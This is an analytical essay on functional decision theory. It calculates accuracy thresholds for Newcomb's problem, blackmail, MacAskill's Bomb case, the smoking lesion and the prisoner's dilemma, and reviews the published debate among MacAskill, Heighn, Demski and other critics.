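A predictor who works from an imperfect model of the agent is like a copy who makes occasional random errors. His forecast still depends on her decision procedure, but less reliably than an exact copy's choice would. An FDT agent should act on this dependence only if it is reliable enough, given what she stands to lose when the predictor is wrong.

### Newcomb's problem at 99%

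Yudkowsky and Soares represent the predictor's errors with a separate node in the graph, "Accurate", which is "accurate" with probability 0.99 and "inaccurate" with probability 0.01. Arrows run to the prediction from this node and from the output of the agent's procedure. The prediction matches the output if the node is "accurate" and is the opposite if it is "inaccurate". Once the agent has set her procedure's output, "Accurate" is the only source of chance left in the graph.

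No arrow runs from the output to the "Accurate" node, so the chance of a mistake stays at 1% whichever output she considers. The two outputs are then worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She therefore takes one box. An EDT agent calculates the same two expected values. Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 as the EDT agent's expected value for taking one box, but this seems to be a mistake, because they use the same probability of 0.99. A CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

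It matters that the predictor is equally good at forecasting both choices. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts "two boxes" for everyone. He is also right 99% of the time, but his forecast doesn't depend on the output of the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent who knew his method would take both boxes. The agent therefore needs to know how often the predictor is right about people who take one box, as well as how often he is right overall.

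### How accurate the predictor must be

Let c be the probability that the predictor is right. The expected values become:

One box: 1,000,000c

Two boxes: 1,001,000(1 − c) + 1,000c = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000c

One box is better when 2,000,000c is greater than 1,001,000, so c must be above 0.5005, or 50.05%.

| Accuracy | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $201,000 |
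| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The threshold is low because the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000. Switching her output from "two boxes" to "one box" raises the probability of a full box from 1 − c to c, a shift of 2c − 1, and one-boxing is better whenever that shift exceeds 0.001. If the transparent box held $500,000 instead, the shift would have to exceed 0.5, so the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

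A very small change in the predictor's accuracy can therefore reverse the recommendation, as Heighn (2022) points out in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. But the reversal has little effect on the expected payoff, because the two options are worth the same at the threshold. An agent who takes one box when the accuracy is really 50.04% gives up only $200 in expectation.

Suppose the predictor was the agent's great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for her to open on her eighteenth birthday. Under FDT, the expected payoff from taking one box is still almost four times that from taking both, though leaving the $1,000 behind can seem absurd when the predictor was mediocre and is long dead. This calculation assumes that he somehow modelled how she would reason, which is hard to imagine because she had not yet been born. If he relied on a family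 trait instead, an FDT agent would take both boxes.

### When both boxes are transparent

Drescher devised a version of the problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

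An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, because her output for "both full" affects how likely she is to see two full boxes. If that output is "one box", she sees the million 99% of the time and takes it. The other 1% of the time she finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", her expected payoff is $11,000, as in the original problem.

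When she finds the second box empty, she can tell that the predictor misjudged her. She then has no reason to leave the $1,000, because he predicted only what she would do if she saw both boxes full. His mistake has cost her the million. FDT does not require her to give up anything more in this problem, although in others it does.

### Mechanical blackmail

One of these is mechanical blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost him and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop it. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay when she gets his letter, and she has now received it.

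CDT and EDT agents pay, since the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output her decision procedure could give on receiving the letter. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an output of "pay" would lead him to send the letter and cost her $1,000, while with "refuse" he would never send it, so she refuses.

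Now let e be the probability that he wrongly expects someone who would refuse to pay up. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that he makes no mistakes about people who would pay. The expected losses are:

Pay: $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

She should refuse if e is below 0.1% and pay if it is above. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and she refuses. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost $1,100. If the blackmailer also overlooked people who would pay, at the same rate e, paying would cost 1,000(1 − e) dollars on average, and the threshold would fall only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001.

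An FDT agent therefore refuses only if the blackmailer is right about refusers more than 99.9% of the time, but she takes one box in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. The thresholds differ because in Newcomb's problem she gives up $1,000 for a better chance at a large sum, while in the blackmail problem refusing puts a large sum at risk to save $1,000.

The calculation treats the blackmailer's error rate as fixed. If he could choose how careful to be, and knew that she would pay anyone with an error rate above 0.1%, he would profit from being careless. She might then do better to refuse careless blackmailers too. To find out, she would need a model of how he chooses his methods, which the problem does not include.

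At an error rate of 0.09%, nine refusers in 10,000 receive the letter anyway. Such an agent knows that she will lose $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should still refuse. Her choice is updateless, so she still counts the far more common cases in which no letter comes and her policy of refusing saves her $1,000.

### The Bomb problem

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which such a policy can do the agent much more harm. She has to take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

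A predictor who died long ago simulated an agent to predict which of two boxes, Left or Right, she would take. If he predicted Right, he put a bomb in Left. If he predicted Left, he put nothing there. He makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note saying that he predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is happy with her life. She is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her choices again, so what she does now cannot earn her a reputation or influence later predictions.

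CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. To see what FDT recommends, suppose that the predictor's question was what she would do on seeing the bomb and the note. There are four possibilities:

| Output on seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb; she takes Left for free | Bomb; she burns to death |
| Right | Bomb; she pays $100 | No bomb; she takes Left for free |

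An FDT agent compares the two rows. Let D be the loss in dollars that would be as bad for her as burning to death. The output "Left" has an expected cost of D divided by a trillion trillion, and the output "Right" has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. As Heighn calculates, "Left" is better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If she values it at $1,000,000, the figure Heighn uses, "Left" has an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar, so she takes Left even though she can see the bomb.

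As in mechanical blackmail, she runs the risk if the error rate is below the price of safety divided by the loss in a disaster. If she values her life at $1,000,000 and safety costs $100, the threshold is one error in 10,000, and she takes Right if the predictor errs more often than that.

### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and the answer can change FDT's recommendation. One possibility, raised in a comment below MacAskill's essay, is that Left was empty in the simulation. The simulated agent would then take Left, since it is free and safe, and an accurate predictor would leave out the bomb. A real agent who found a bomb would know that the predictor had erred. Her choice on seeing a bomb would not have influenced the prediction, so she could take Right without making a bomb any more likely. In this case FDT agrees with CDT and EDT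 in recommending Right. It recommends Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

The note causes a further difficulty if an agent always takes whichever box the predictor says she will not take. If he always leaves an honest note, he is wrong about her every time, so he cannot have an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. Comments on a later post by Heighn raise this problem. It disappears if he forecasts only what she would do in one situation, as in the table and in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If that situation is seeing the bomb, an agent who contradicts every note would take Left, so the predictor would almost always leave Left empty. What she did on finding it empty would not make his forecast wrong.

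### The objection from certainty

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of the payoff of each act, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. She has no probabilities to weigh, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility. MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory should respect this principle, and that FDT violates it by choosing death over losing $100.

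MacAskill holds that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence. He adds that even if nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact, a similar principle would cover near-certainty. This seems right, since his objection to functional decision theory loses little force if the agent is only 99.9% sure that the bomb is real.

MacAskill suggests assessing dispositions and acts separately, both by their expected effects. He says that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, and he thinks much the same is true of blackmail. The blogger omnizoid makes the same distinction in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), arguing that FDT is often a good account of what kind of agent to be but a terrible account of what is wise to do in a particular situation.

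MacAskill does not apply the distinction to Bomb, where he thinks FDT does very poorly even by Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred standard, the amount of utility achieved. Someone who did apply it could say that a disposition to take Left was the best one to have when the predictor ran his simulation, even though taking Left is the wrong act. But an agent cannot follow both assessments. If she takes Right whenever she sees a bomb, she does not have the disposition to take Left, and an accurate predictor will have noticed. A defender of the distinction can accept this and hold that the best disposition sometimes leads to irrational acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so.

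### Judging the policy over all cases

Heighn (2021) replies in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* that MacAskill has chosen the one case in a trillion trillion in which the predictor fails. In all the others, an agent who would take Left finds no bomb and saves $100. Heighn quotes another LessWrong user, Vaniver, who likens judging the agent by the exceptional case to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost.

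Neither comparison quite fits, because the agent in Bomb already knows the result and can still back out for $100. The passengers did not know that their plane would crash, and the gambler placed the bet before the result was known. She is more like a gambler who can cancel a bet after seeing the dice. A defender of FDT can answer that a predictor would foresee the cancellation, so an agent who would cancel never gets the good odds. This is true, and it explains why she would want to be unable to cancel, but it does not show that she should go ahead when she can still cancel.

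In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn argues that taking Left is just as rational as paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. She values her life at $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents would not pay once they were safe, so the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, compared with $990,000 for an agent who would refuse.

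Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay once she reaches the city, but paying also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since she is already safe and would be richer if she kept the money. Anyone who finds the principle obvious in Bomb should therefore consider whether it applies to the hitchhiker too. The two cases may feel so different because the hitchhiker who pays has already benefited from being someone who pays, since she is alive because the driver judged her correctly. An agent who takes Left when it contains a bomb has gained nothing from her policy, because the predictor misjudged her, so she is closer to the refuser who receives the blackmail letter by mistake.

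### Might she be the simulation?

Heighn gives a different reply in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). The predictor ran a simulation of the agent, and the simulated agent must have seen the same relevant things as the real one. The agent therefore cannot tell which of the two she is, and Heighn denies that she takes Left knowing that it will kill her. If she is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the box empty. If she would take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so when she sees one she should think she is very likely the simulation.

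This reply works only if the simulation has experiences that she could mistake for her own. A reader's comment describes a version in which the predictor carefully analyses her brain instead of simulating her. FDT still recommends Left, because the forecast still depends on her decision procedure, but she can no longer suspect that she is the simulation. That suspicion therefore cannot be FDT's general reason for taking Left.

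This argument may not persuade a selfish agent even in the original story. The comment on MacAskill's essay about what the simulation sees also covers an agent who cares only about what happens to herself, whether she is the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing once she has chosen, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. She should therefore take Right. This reasoning supports Left only if the simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one.

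### The premise that divides them

Both sides can accept the same figures. An agent who could bind herself before the predictor ran his simulation would do best to bind herself to Left. An agent who is certain that she is real and that the bomb is in front of her will die if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right. The two sides disagree about whether a rational act must be best given everything the agent knows when she acts. MacAskill assumes that it must, and Guaranteed Payoffs applies this assumption to an agent who knows everything relevant. Defenders of FDT reject the assumption because they evaluate her choice updatelessly, using the probabilities that held before she saw anything.

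Demski gives the clearest account of the FDT side. He thinks a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that the probabilities in this description are the right ones for judging their choices. An FDT agent offered a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor involved, would pay the fee. CDT and EDT agents see no important difference between that offer and Bomb. Demski also relates the disagreement to a distinction in game theory between strategies that are optimal for the game as a whole and strategies that are optimal from every point a player might reach. Taking Left is optimal for the game as a whole, but the stricter requirement rules it out after the agent sees the bomb.

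MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would have absurd results in other cases. Someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tried both avocado and hummus and prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski answers that the agent chooses a response to each thing she might learn, so even by her earlier probabilities, the best plan is to order hummus if she finds that she prefers it. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't resolve Bomb, where the plan that looks best beforehand requires the agent to do something she knows will kill her.

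The two sides disagree about whether to condition on the visible bomb, not about whether a forecast can depend on the agent's procedure. EDT agents show that these questions are separate, because they take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but take Right in Bomb. MacAskill's case therefore counts against leaving the agent's observation out of the condition in FDT's formula. It gives no reason to defect against an exact copy, or to take both boxes when one of them is opaque. Restoring the observation would have drawbacks, since the agent would then take both transparent boxes, pay the blackmailer and refuse to pay the driver.

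Even an FDT agent should take Right if she has a modest doubt about the story. Suppose that, before counting the bomb as evidence, she assigns probability 1 − q to the possibility that nobody modelled her and the bomb would be in Left whatever her procedure outputs. Taking Left then has an expected cost of at least (1 − q) × $1,000,000, while taking Right costs about $100, so she should take Left only if q is above 99.99%. A real person who found a bomb and a note from a dead predictor could hardly be that sure that the forecast depended on how she reasons.

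## A correlation that may not come from a shared procedure

An FDT agent who knows that a predictor looks only at eye colour takes both boxes. But she will often not know whether an accurate forecast comes from a trait or from a model of her reasoning.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known correlation that FDT tells an agent to ignore comes from the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980 and which involves no predictor. In this problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

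A CDT agent smokes, because smoking cannot give her the lesion. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the EDT agent's expected value on the assumption that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, and get $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for refraining. She would assign the same values to taking two boxes and one box, respectively, in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper showed in 1978 that the two problems have the same probabilities and payoffs, and they argued that a rational agent could not consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in this one.

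An FDT agent does both. In her graph for the lesion, no arrow runs from her procedure's output to the cancer, so she expects the same chance of cancer whichever output she considers. The lesion also affects what she wants, which complicates the model. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she does not, and that she cannot tell which preference she has. A procedure with the taste for smoking determines what she does only if she has the lesion. If she has it with probability p, the output "smoke" is worth p × $1,000 more than "refrain", so she smokes.

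Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to see, without assuming FDT, that the two problems differ. Suppose that before the predictor forecasts her choice, a CDT agent can bind herself to take only one box, and that before any cancer spreads, she can bind herself to give up smoking. She makes the first commitment because it makes the million more likely, but she turns down the second because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her health.

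### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and an agent can usually feel what she wants. Suppose she notices the craving and concludes that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is now 99% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000. Smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so an EDT agent smokes.

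The tickle defence has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. An agent who already knows her own disposition learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. EDT with this defence therefore gives the same advice as CDT in both problems.

Eells also objected that the lesion problem is contrived, because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem misleads the EDT agent. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot correlate with the lesion. The statistics can be true only if the people around her choose in some other way without her knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical importance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

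They prefer an example in which self-knowledge does not help. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter. Paying would now show that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays, even if she knows exactly what she wants and what she is going to do.

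CDT and FDT agents refuse. An FDT agent recognises that her output affects whether the letter comes, since the predictor has modelled her, but doesn't affect whether she has termites. An agent who pays has termites just as often as one who refuses, and also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound. This is a better argument than the lesion for separating dependence from evidence, because the same problem includes a letter that depends on her procedure and termites that her choice is only evidence about.

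### Predictors who read a trait

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's problem from the lesion by saying that a predictor reasons about the agent and a lesion does not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that many predictors do not reason about the agent either. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor might ask only where the agent comes from. He might instead know how she has acted before, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends taking two boxes in the vast majority of such problems, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason for adopting the theory.

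The text of the FDT paper supports part of this complaint. Its statement of Newcomb's problem describes the predictor only as reliable, with a 99% record. The assumption that the predictor builds a representation of the agent comes later, in the discussion of subjunctive dependence. So the problem as stated does not settle what FDT recommends.

MacAskill's examples differ, though, in how far the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. Nationality is the clearest case of a correlation without such dependence, because no output of her procedure would change where she was born. If the predictor has instead watched her face the same boxes before, his notes depend on her procedure as a scribe's notes depend on the calculator they are copied from. If he has only seen how she tips waiters, the link is much weaker, because her procedure was responding to other inputs.

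Several commenters on MacAskill's essay think that taking both boxes is right when the predictor goes by nationality. An Englishwoman who knows the predictor's method cannot get the million, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. One commenter points out that EDT agrees, because once she takes her nationality into account, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. EDT and FDT differ only if she does not know whether she has the trait the predictor uses, such as a gene she has never been tested for. An EDT agent without the tickle defence then takes one box, hoping to learn that she has the gene associated with one-boxing, while an FDT agent takes both.

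Demski suggests calling these evidential Newcomb problems, and calling a problem functional when the forecast depends on the procedure. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, while the untested gene case is evidential but not functional. MacAskill answers that accepting two-boxing here removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Many people do react that way at first, but it is less clear that they still do once they learn that the predictor looked only at a passport.

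Demski has some sympathy with the worry that FDT takes two boxes too often, and he describes how even a forecast based on nationality might depend a little on the agent's procedure. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, which is part of the reason a particular Scot takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, the others who grew up with the tale might have done the same. That would have changed the statistics for Scots, though perhaps not the forecast. If the predictor goes by the majority, a drop in two-boxers from 70% to 60% makes no difference, but with a drop from 55% to 45% the predictor fills the box.

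Trait-reading may also become less accurate over time. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to MacAskill and other critics, describes a case in which Scots take one box because they follow something like FDT, while the predictor looks only at nationality. Once Scots realise that he looks only at nationality, they should take both boxes, and they will get $1,001,000 each because he still expects them to take one. His predictions about Scots will then be wrong. As with the smoking lesion, the correlation can persist only among people who do not know about it or do not reason in this way.

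### From reading a trait to running a simulation

MacAskill next argues that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. Suppose a physical process, S, makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT then recommends two boxes. Now suppose S affects the money only through an agent, who inspects S and fills the box if S will make the chooser take one box. MacAskill presumes that a defender of FDT would now recommend one box, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through an agent, who might barely understand what he is doing.

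Heighn replies that FDT recommends two boxes in both versions, because someone who merely inspects S does not compute the chooser's function. This follows from the definition of subjunctive dependence, though the FDT paper's references to "predictor-like" and "lesion-like" things make MacAskill's reading understandable.

MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. He imagines a series of Newcomb problems in which S becomes slightly more complicated at each step, until it is a predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking both boxes in the first problem and only one in the last, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse its recommendation. MacAskill finds it very implausible that such a small change could have this effect.

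Defenders point out that every theory of choice has such reversals. In Vaniver's example, a traveller choosing between two hotels switches abruptly when the price of one rises slightly above the other's. Demski adds that a tiny change can also reverse CDT's advice, for instance a change in the bias of a coin that decides which of two causal structures the agent will face.

These comparisons do not fully answer the objection. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which she picks. If dependence is all or nothing, MacAskill's series has no point where the options are almost equally good. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual prizes, taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking two at every step before dependence begins, and $979,000 better at every step from then on. To remove this jump in value, a defender of the theory must say either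 that dependence comes in degrees or that the agent is unsure where it begins.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares two predictors who always make the same forecast. One checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other simulates the agent, and errs in exactly the cases where gene and choice disagree. The first box holds $3,000 if the predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the second box, which holds $1,000. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor checks the gene, and only the first box if the predictor simulates the agent. But if both predictors send a signal and the first signal to arrive determines what is in the first box, it seems irrelevant which arrives first, because the signals never differ.

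Some readers replied that FDT recommends taking two boxes against both methods, because if the simulation must agree with the gene, nothing the agent's procedure outputs can change what the simulation does. They are right if "always" means that the agreement would hold even if her procedure had a different output, since the simulation is then in effect a test for the gene. But if the two methods merely happen to agree on everyone's actual choices, a different output would have changed the simulation and left the gene alone. FDT then does give different advice for the two methods, and it matters to an FDT agent which signal arrives first. Someone who thinks that only actual agreement should count will find this absurd, but they have already rejected FDT's distinction between dependence and correlation.

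### When the agent does not know the predictor's method

An agent in MacAskill's series would rarely know exactly how the predictor worked. One commenter on his critique suggests assigning some probability to the situation being like the smoking lesion and the rest to its being like Newcomb's problem. The commenter gives no figures, so the following example is illustrative and does not come from the published debate.

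Let r be the probability that the predictor models the agent's procedure. Otherwise he reads a trait that she does not know she has. He is right 99% of the time with either method, and the boxes hold the usual prizes. Let t be the probability that the opaque box is full if he reads the trait. Her two outputs are worth:

One box: r × 0.99 × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × t × $1,000,000

Two boxes: r × 0.01 × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × t × $1,000,000 + $1,000

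The terms with t are the same in both lines, so they drop out of the comparison. One box is better if

r × 0.98 × $1,000,000 > $1,000

which holds when r is above about 0.1%. Here r does the work of the shared-procedure probability q. If the full opaque box held only $2,000, r would have to be above about 51%. The table shows how much more one box is worth than two.

| Probability of modelling (r) | $1,000,000 prize | $2,000 prize |
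|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | −$20 | −$998 |
| 10% | $97,000 | −$804 |
| 60% | $587,000 | $176 |
| 100% | $979,000 | $960 |

An EDT agent who does not know her trait would take one box in every row, because the predictor is equally accurate either way. A CDT agent would take two boxes in every row, so only the FDT agent's choice depends on r.

These figures weaken MacAskill's claim that FDT recommends two boxes in most Newcomb problems. The claim holds for predictors known to read a trait. But with $1,000,000 at stake, an FDT agent who is unsure of the predictor's method takes two boxes only if she is about 99.9% sure that it is not modelling her, because wrongly trusting that its prediction depends on her choice costs her only $1,000. In the Bomb problem, the same mistake could kill her, so doubt about the predictor favours the cautious act.

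The figures also make the change along the series gradual. Suppose the series has 100 predictors, and the agent thinks it 1% likely that the first one models her, 2% likely that the second does, and so on up to certainty. With the $2,000 prize, each step raises the value of taking one box, relative to taking two, by $19.60. Against the 51st predictor, taking two boxes is worth 40 cents more, so she takes two. Against the 52nd, taking one box is worth $19.20 more, so she takes one. The advice still switches between one predictor and the next, but only where the options are nearly equal in value, as with the hotels.

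A long record of accurate forecasts would not help her estimate r, since both methods produce the same record. She would need cases in which the trait does not predict the reasoning, such as siblings who share the gene but have thought about the problem differently. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends randomised trials for this purpose. For example, an experimenter could randomly vary the sum in the transparent box and tell the predictor the amount. If it rose to $900,000, many people would change their minds. A predictor who followed their reasoning would change his forecasts, while one who looked only at a gene would not.

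### Whether two processes compute the same function

The calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether the predictor models the agent's procedure. MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like a familiar one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the familiar one would not. Given 2 + 2, it displays −4. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two machines compute different functions. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation decides between these descriptions. If he is right, it is arbitrary whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure, even when the predictor simulates her.

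Heighn answers that how people read a display cannot change what a machine does. The calculators compute different functions, but the foreign one has to work out the ordinary sum before it can add the sign, so both depend on that sum. A reader objects that one could equally describe the familiar calculator as working out −4 and dropping the sign. That seems right, but it does little to weaken FDT, because the two displays depend on a common result under either description.

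Another reply is that differences in notation don't affect the choice. If the simulation prints "deux boîtes" where the agent would say "two boxes", the predictor still leaves the box empty. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds a decision rule on this point. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes elsewhere that match her decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs, just as the calculators match once the minus signs are removed. She weights each match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if acting on one would raise her expected utility. She finds no such match with a gene, since she would need evidence that the gene varied with her decision.

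A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay proposes counting two programs as the same if knowing what one does provides a shortcut to working out what the other does, rather than comparing their outputs directly. Suppose one twin runs in the programming language C in a red room, and the other runs in a blue room in a language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters. The first twin can prove that neither difference affects the choice, and therefore that if its procedure cooperates, its twin's does too. The test does not rely on statistics, but it needs programs that allow such proofs, which rules out most human predictors.

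MacAskill also warns that, with sufficiently contrived labels, relabelling can make almost any complicated process match almost any other. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure in this way, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes. *Pragmatic FDT* replies that she needs a match she can understand and use, and that nobody has proposed one. Its tests would also help, because labels made up to fit past events would probably fail on new ones. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude contrived matches, and regards this as one of the main obstacles to finding one.

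He also suggests that dependence may be subjective, as many Bayesians think probabilities are. The agent could then give r a value without assuming that an objective fact determines it. The drawback is that two FDT agents with the same evidence might draw different graphs and choose differently, with neither making a mistake. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts a similar result, since its agents may differ in their ability to find matches.

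None of these proposals clearly divides the cases in the middle of MacAskill's series. Suppose a predictor keeps a table of how often people of each age and occupation take one box at each prize. His forecasts respond to the prize, as a simulation's would, but any one agent's reasoning has almost no effect on them. Suppose he then adds columns for the arguments people find convincing, then for how they weigh one argument against another, until the table reproduces each step of a particular FDT agent's reasoning. With each new column, she can become more confident that he is modelling her, and given that confidence, her choice follows from the prizes. But the formula doesn't specify how much each column should raise her confidence.

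## A prisoner's dilemma with someone who may or may not reason as you do

An FDT agent who doesn't know whether the other player in a prisoner's dilemma shares her procedure must weigh what she gains by cooperating if he does against what she loses if he doesn't. Both amounts depend on the payoffs, so a probability of a shared procedure that is high enough to justify cooperating in one dilemma can be too low in another.

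### How likely a shared procedure must be

Let T be what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, R what each gets for mutual cooperation, P what each gets for mutual defection, and S what a player gets for cooperating against a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The other player runs the agent's procedure with probability q, in which case the two choose alike. Otherwise he cooperates with probability c, whatever her procedure outputs. Her two outputs are worth:

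Cooperate: q × R + (1 − q) × [c × R + (1 − c) × S]

Defect: q × P + (1 − q) × [c × T + (1 − c) × P]

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that cooperating is better if

q(R − P) > (1 − q)[c(T − R) + (1 − c)(P − S)]

The left side is the gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, multiplied by the probability that her output determines both players' choices. The square brackets contain her average loss from cooperating with a player whose choice doesn't depend on hers. If he cooperates, she loses T − R by not exploiting him, and if he defects, she loses P − S by letting him exploit her.

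With the payoffs from the twin dilemma, cooperating with an unrelated player costs $1,000 whatever he does, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth $999,000. She should therefore cooperate if q is above 0.1%. Even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that a stranger shares her procedure, she gains $9,000 on average by cooperating.

Few prisoner's dilemmas reward cooperation so richly. If T, R, P and S are $5, $3, $1 and $0, the condition becomes

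q > (1 + c) / (3 + c)

The threshold is one third if unrelated players always defect, three sevenths (about 43%) if they cooperate half the time, and one half if they always cooperate. It rises as she expects more cooperation from unrelated players because, with these payoffs, defecting gains her $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector. If q is 40%, she should cooperate only if she expects fewer than a third of unrelated players to cooperate.

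### The probability of a match

An EDT agent does not need to know why the other player might choose as she does. Let m be the match probability, and suppose it is the same whichever act she chooses. She compares mR + (1 − m)S for cooperating with mP + (1 − m)T for defecting, and cooperates if

m > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, m must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

Lewis (1979) derived a threshold of this kind in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He points out that the easiest replica of oneself to find is another person in the same predicament. That person may be a poor replica, but with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, an EDT agent declines the $1,000 as long as the chance that the other player chooses as she does, averaged over her two acts, is above 50.05%. Lewis himself followed CDT, so he would take the $1,000 however alike the players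 were.

The FDT and EDT thresholds correspond if c is one half and any matching not due to a shared procedure is pure chance. Then m is q + (1 − q)/2, so a q of 3/7 gives an m of 5/7. The table shows this for three sets of payoffs, the last of which uses prison terms.

| T, R, P, S | Lowest q for FDT, if c is one half | Lowest m for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
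| $5, $3, $1, $0 | 42.9% | 71.4% |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 years in prison | 50% | 75% |

If c is not one half, a single value of m is not enough. Suppose q is 40% and unrelated players cooperate a quarter of the time. The other player then matches a cooperator 55% of the time and a defector 85% of the time. An EDT agent who uses both figures gets the same expected payoffs as an FDT agent if her act is not evidence about q.

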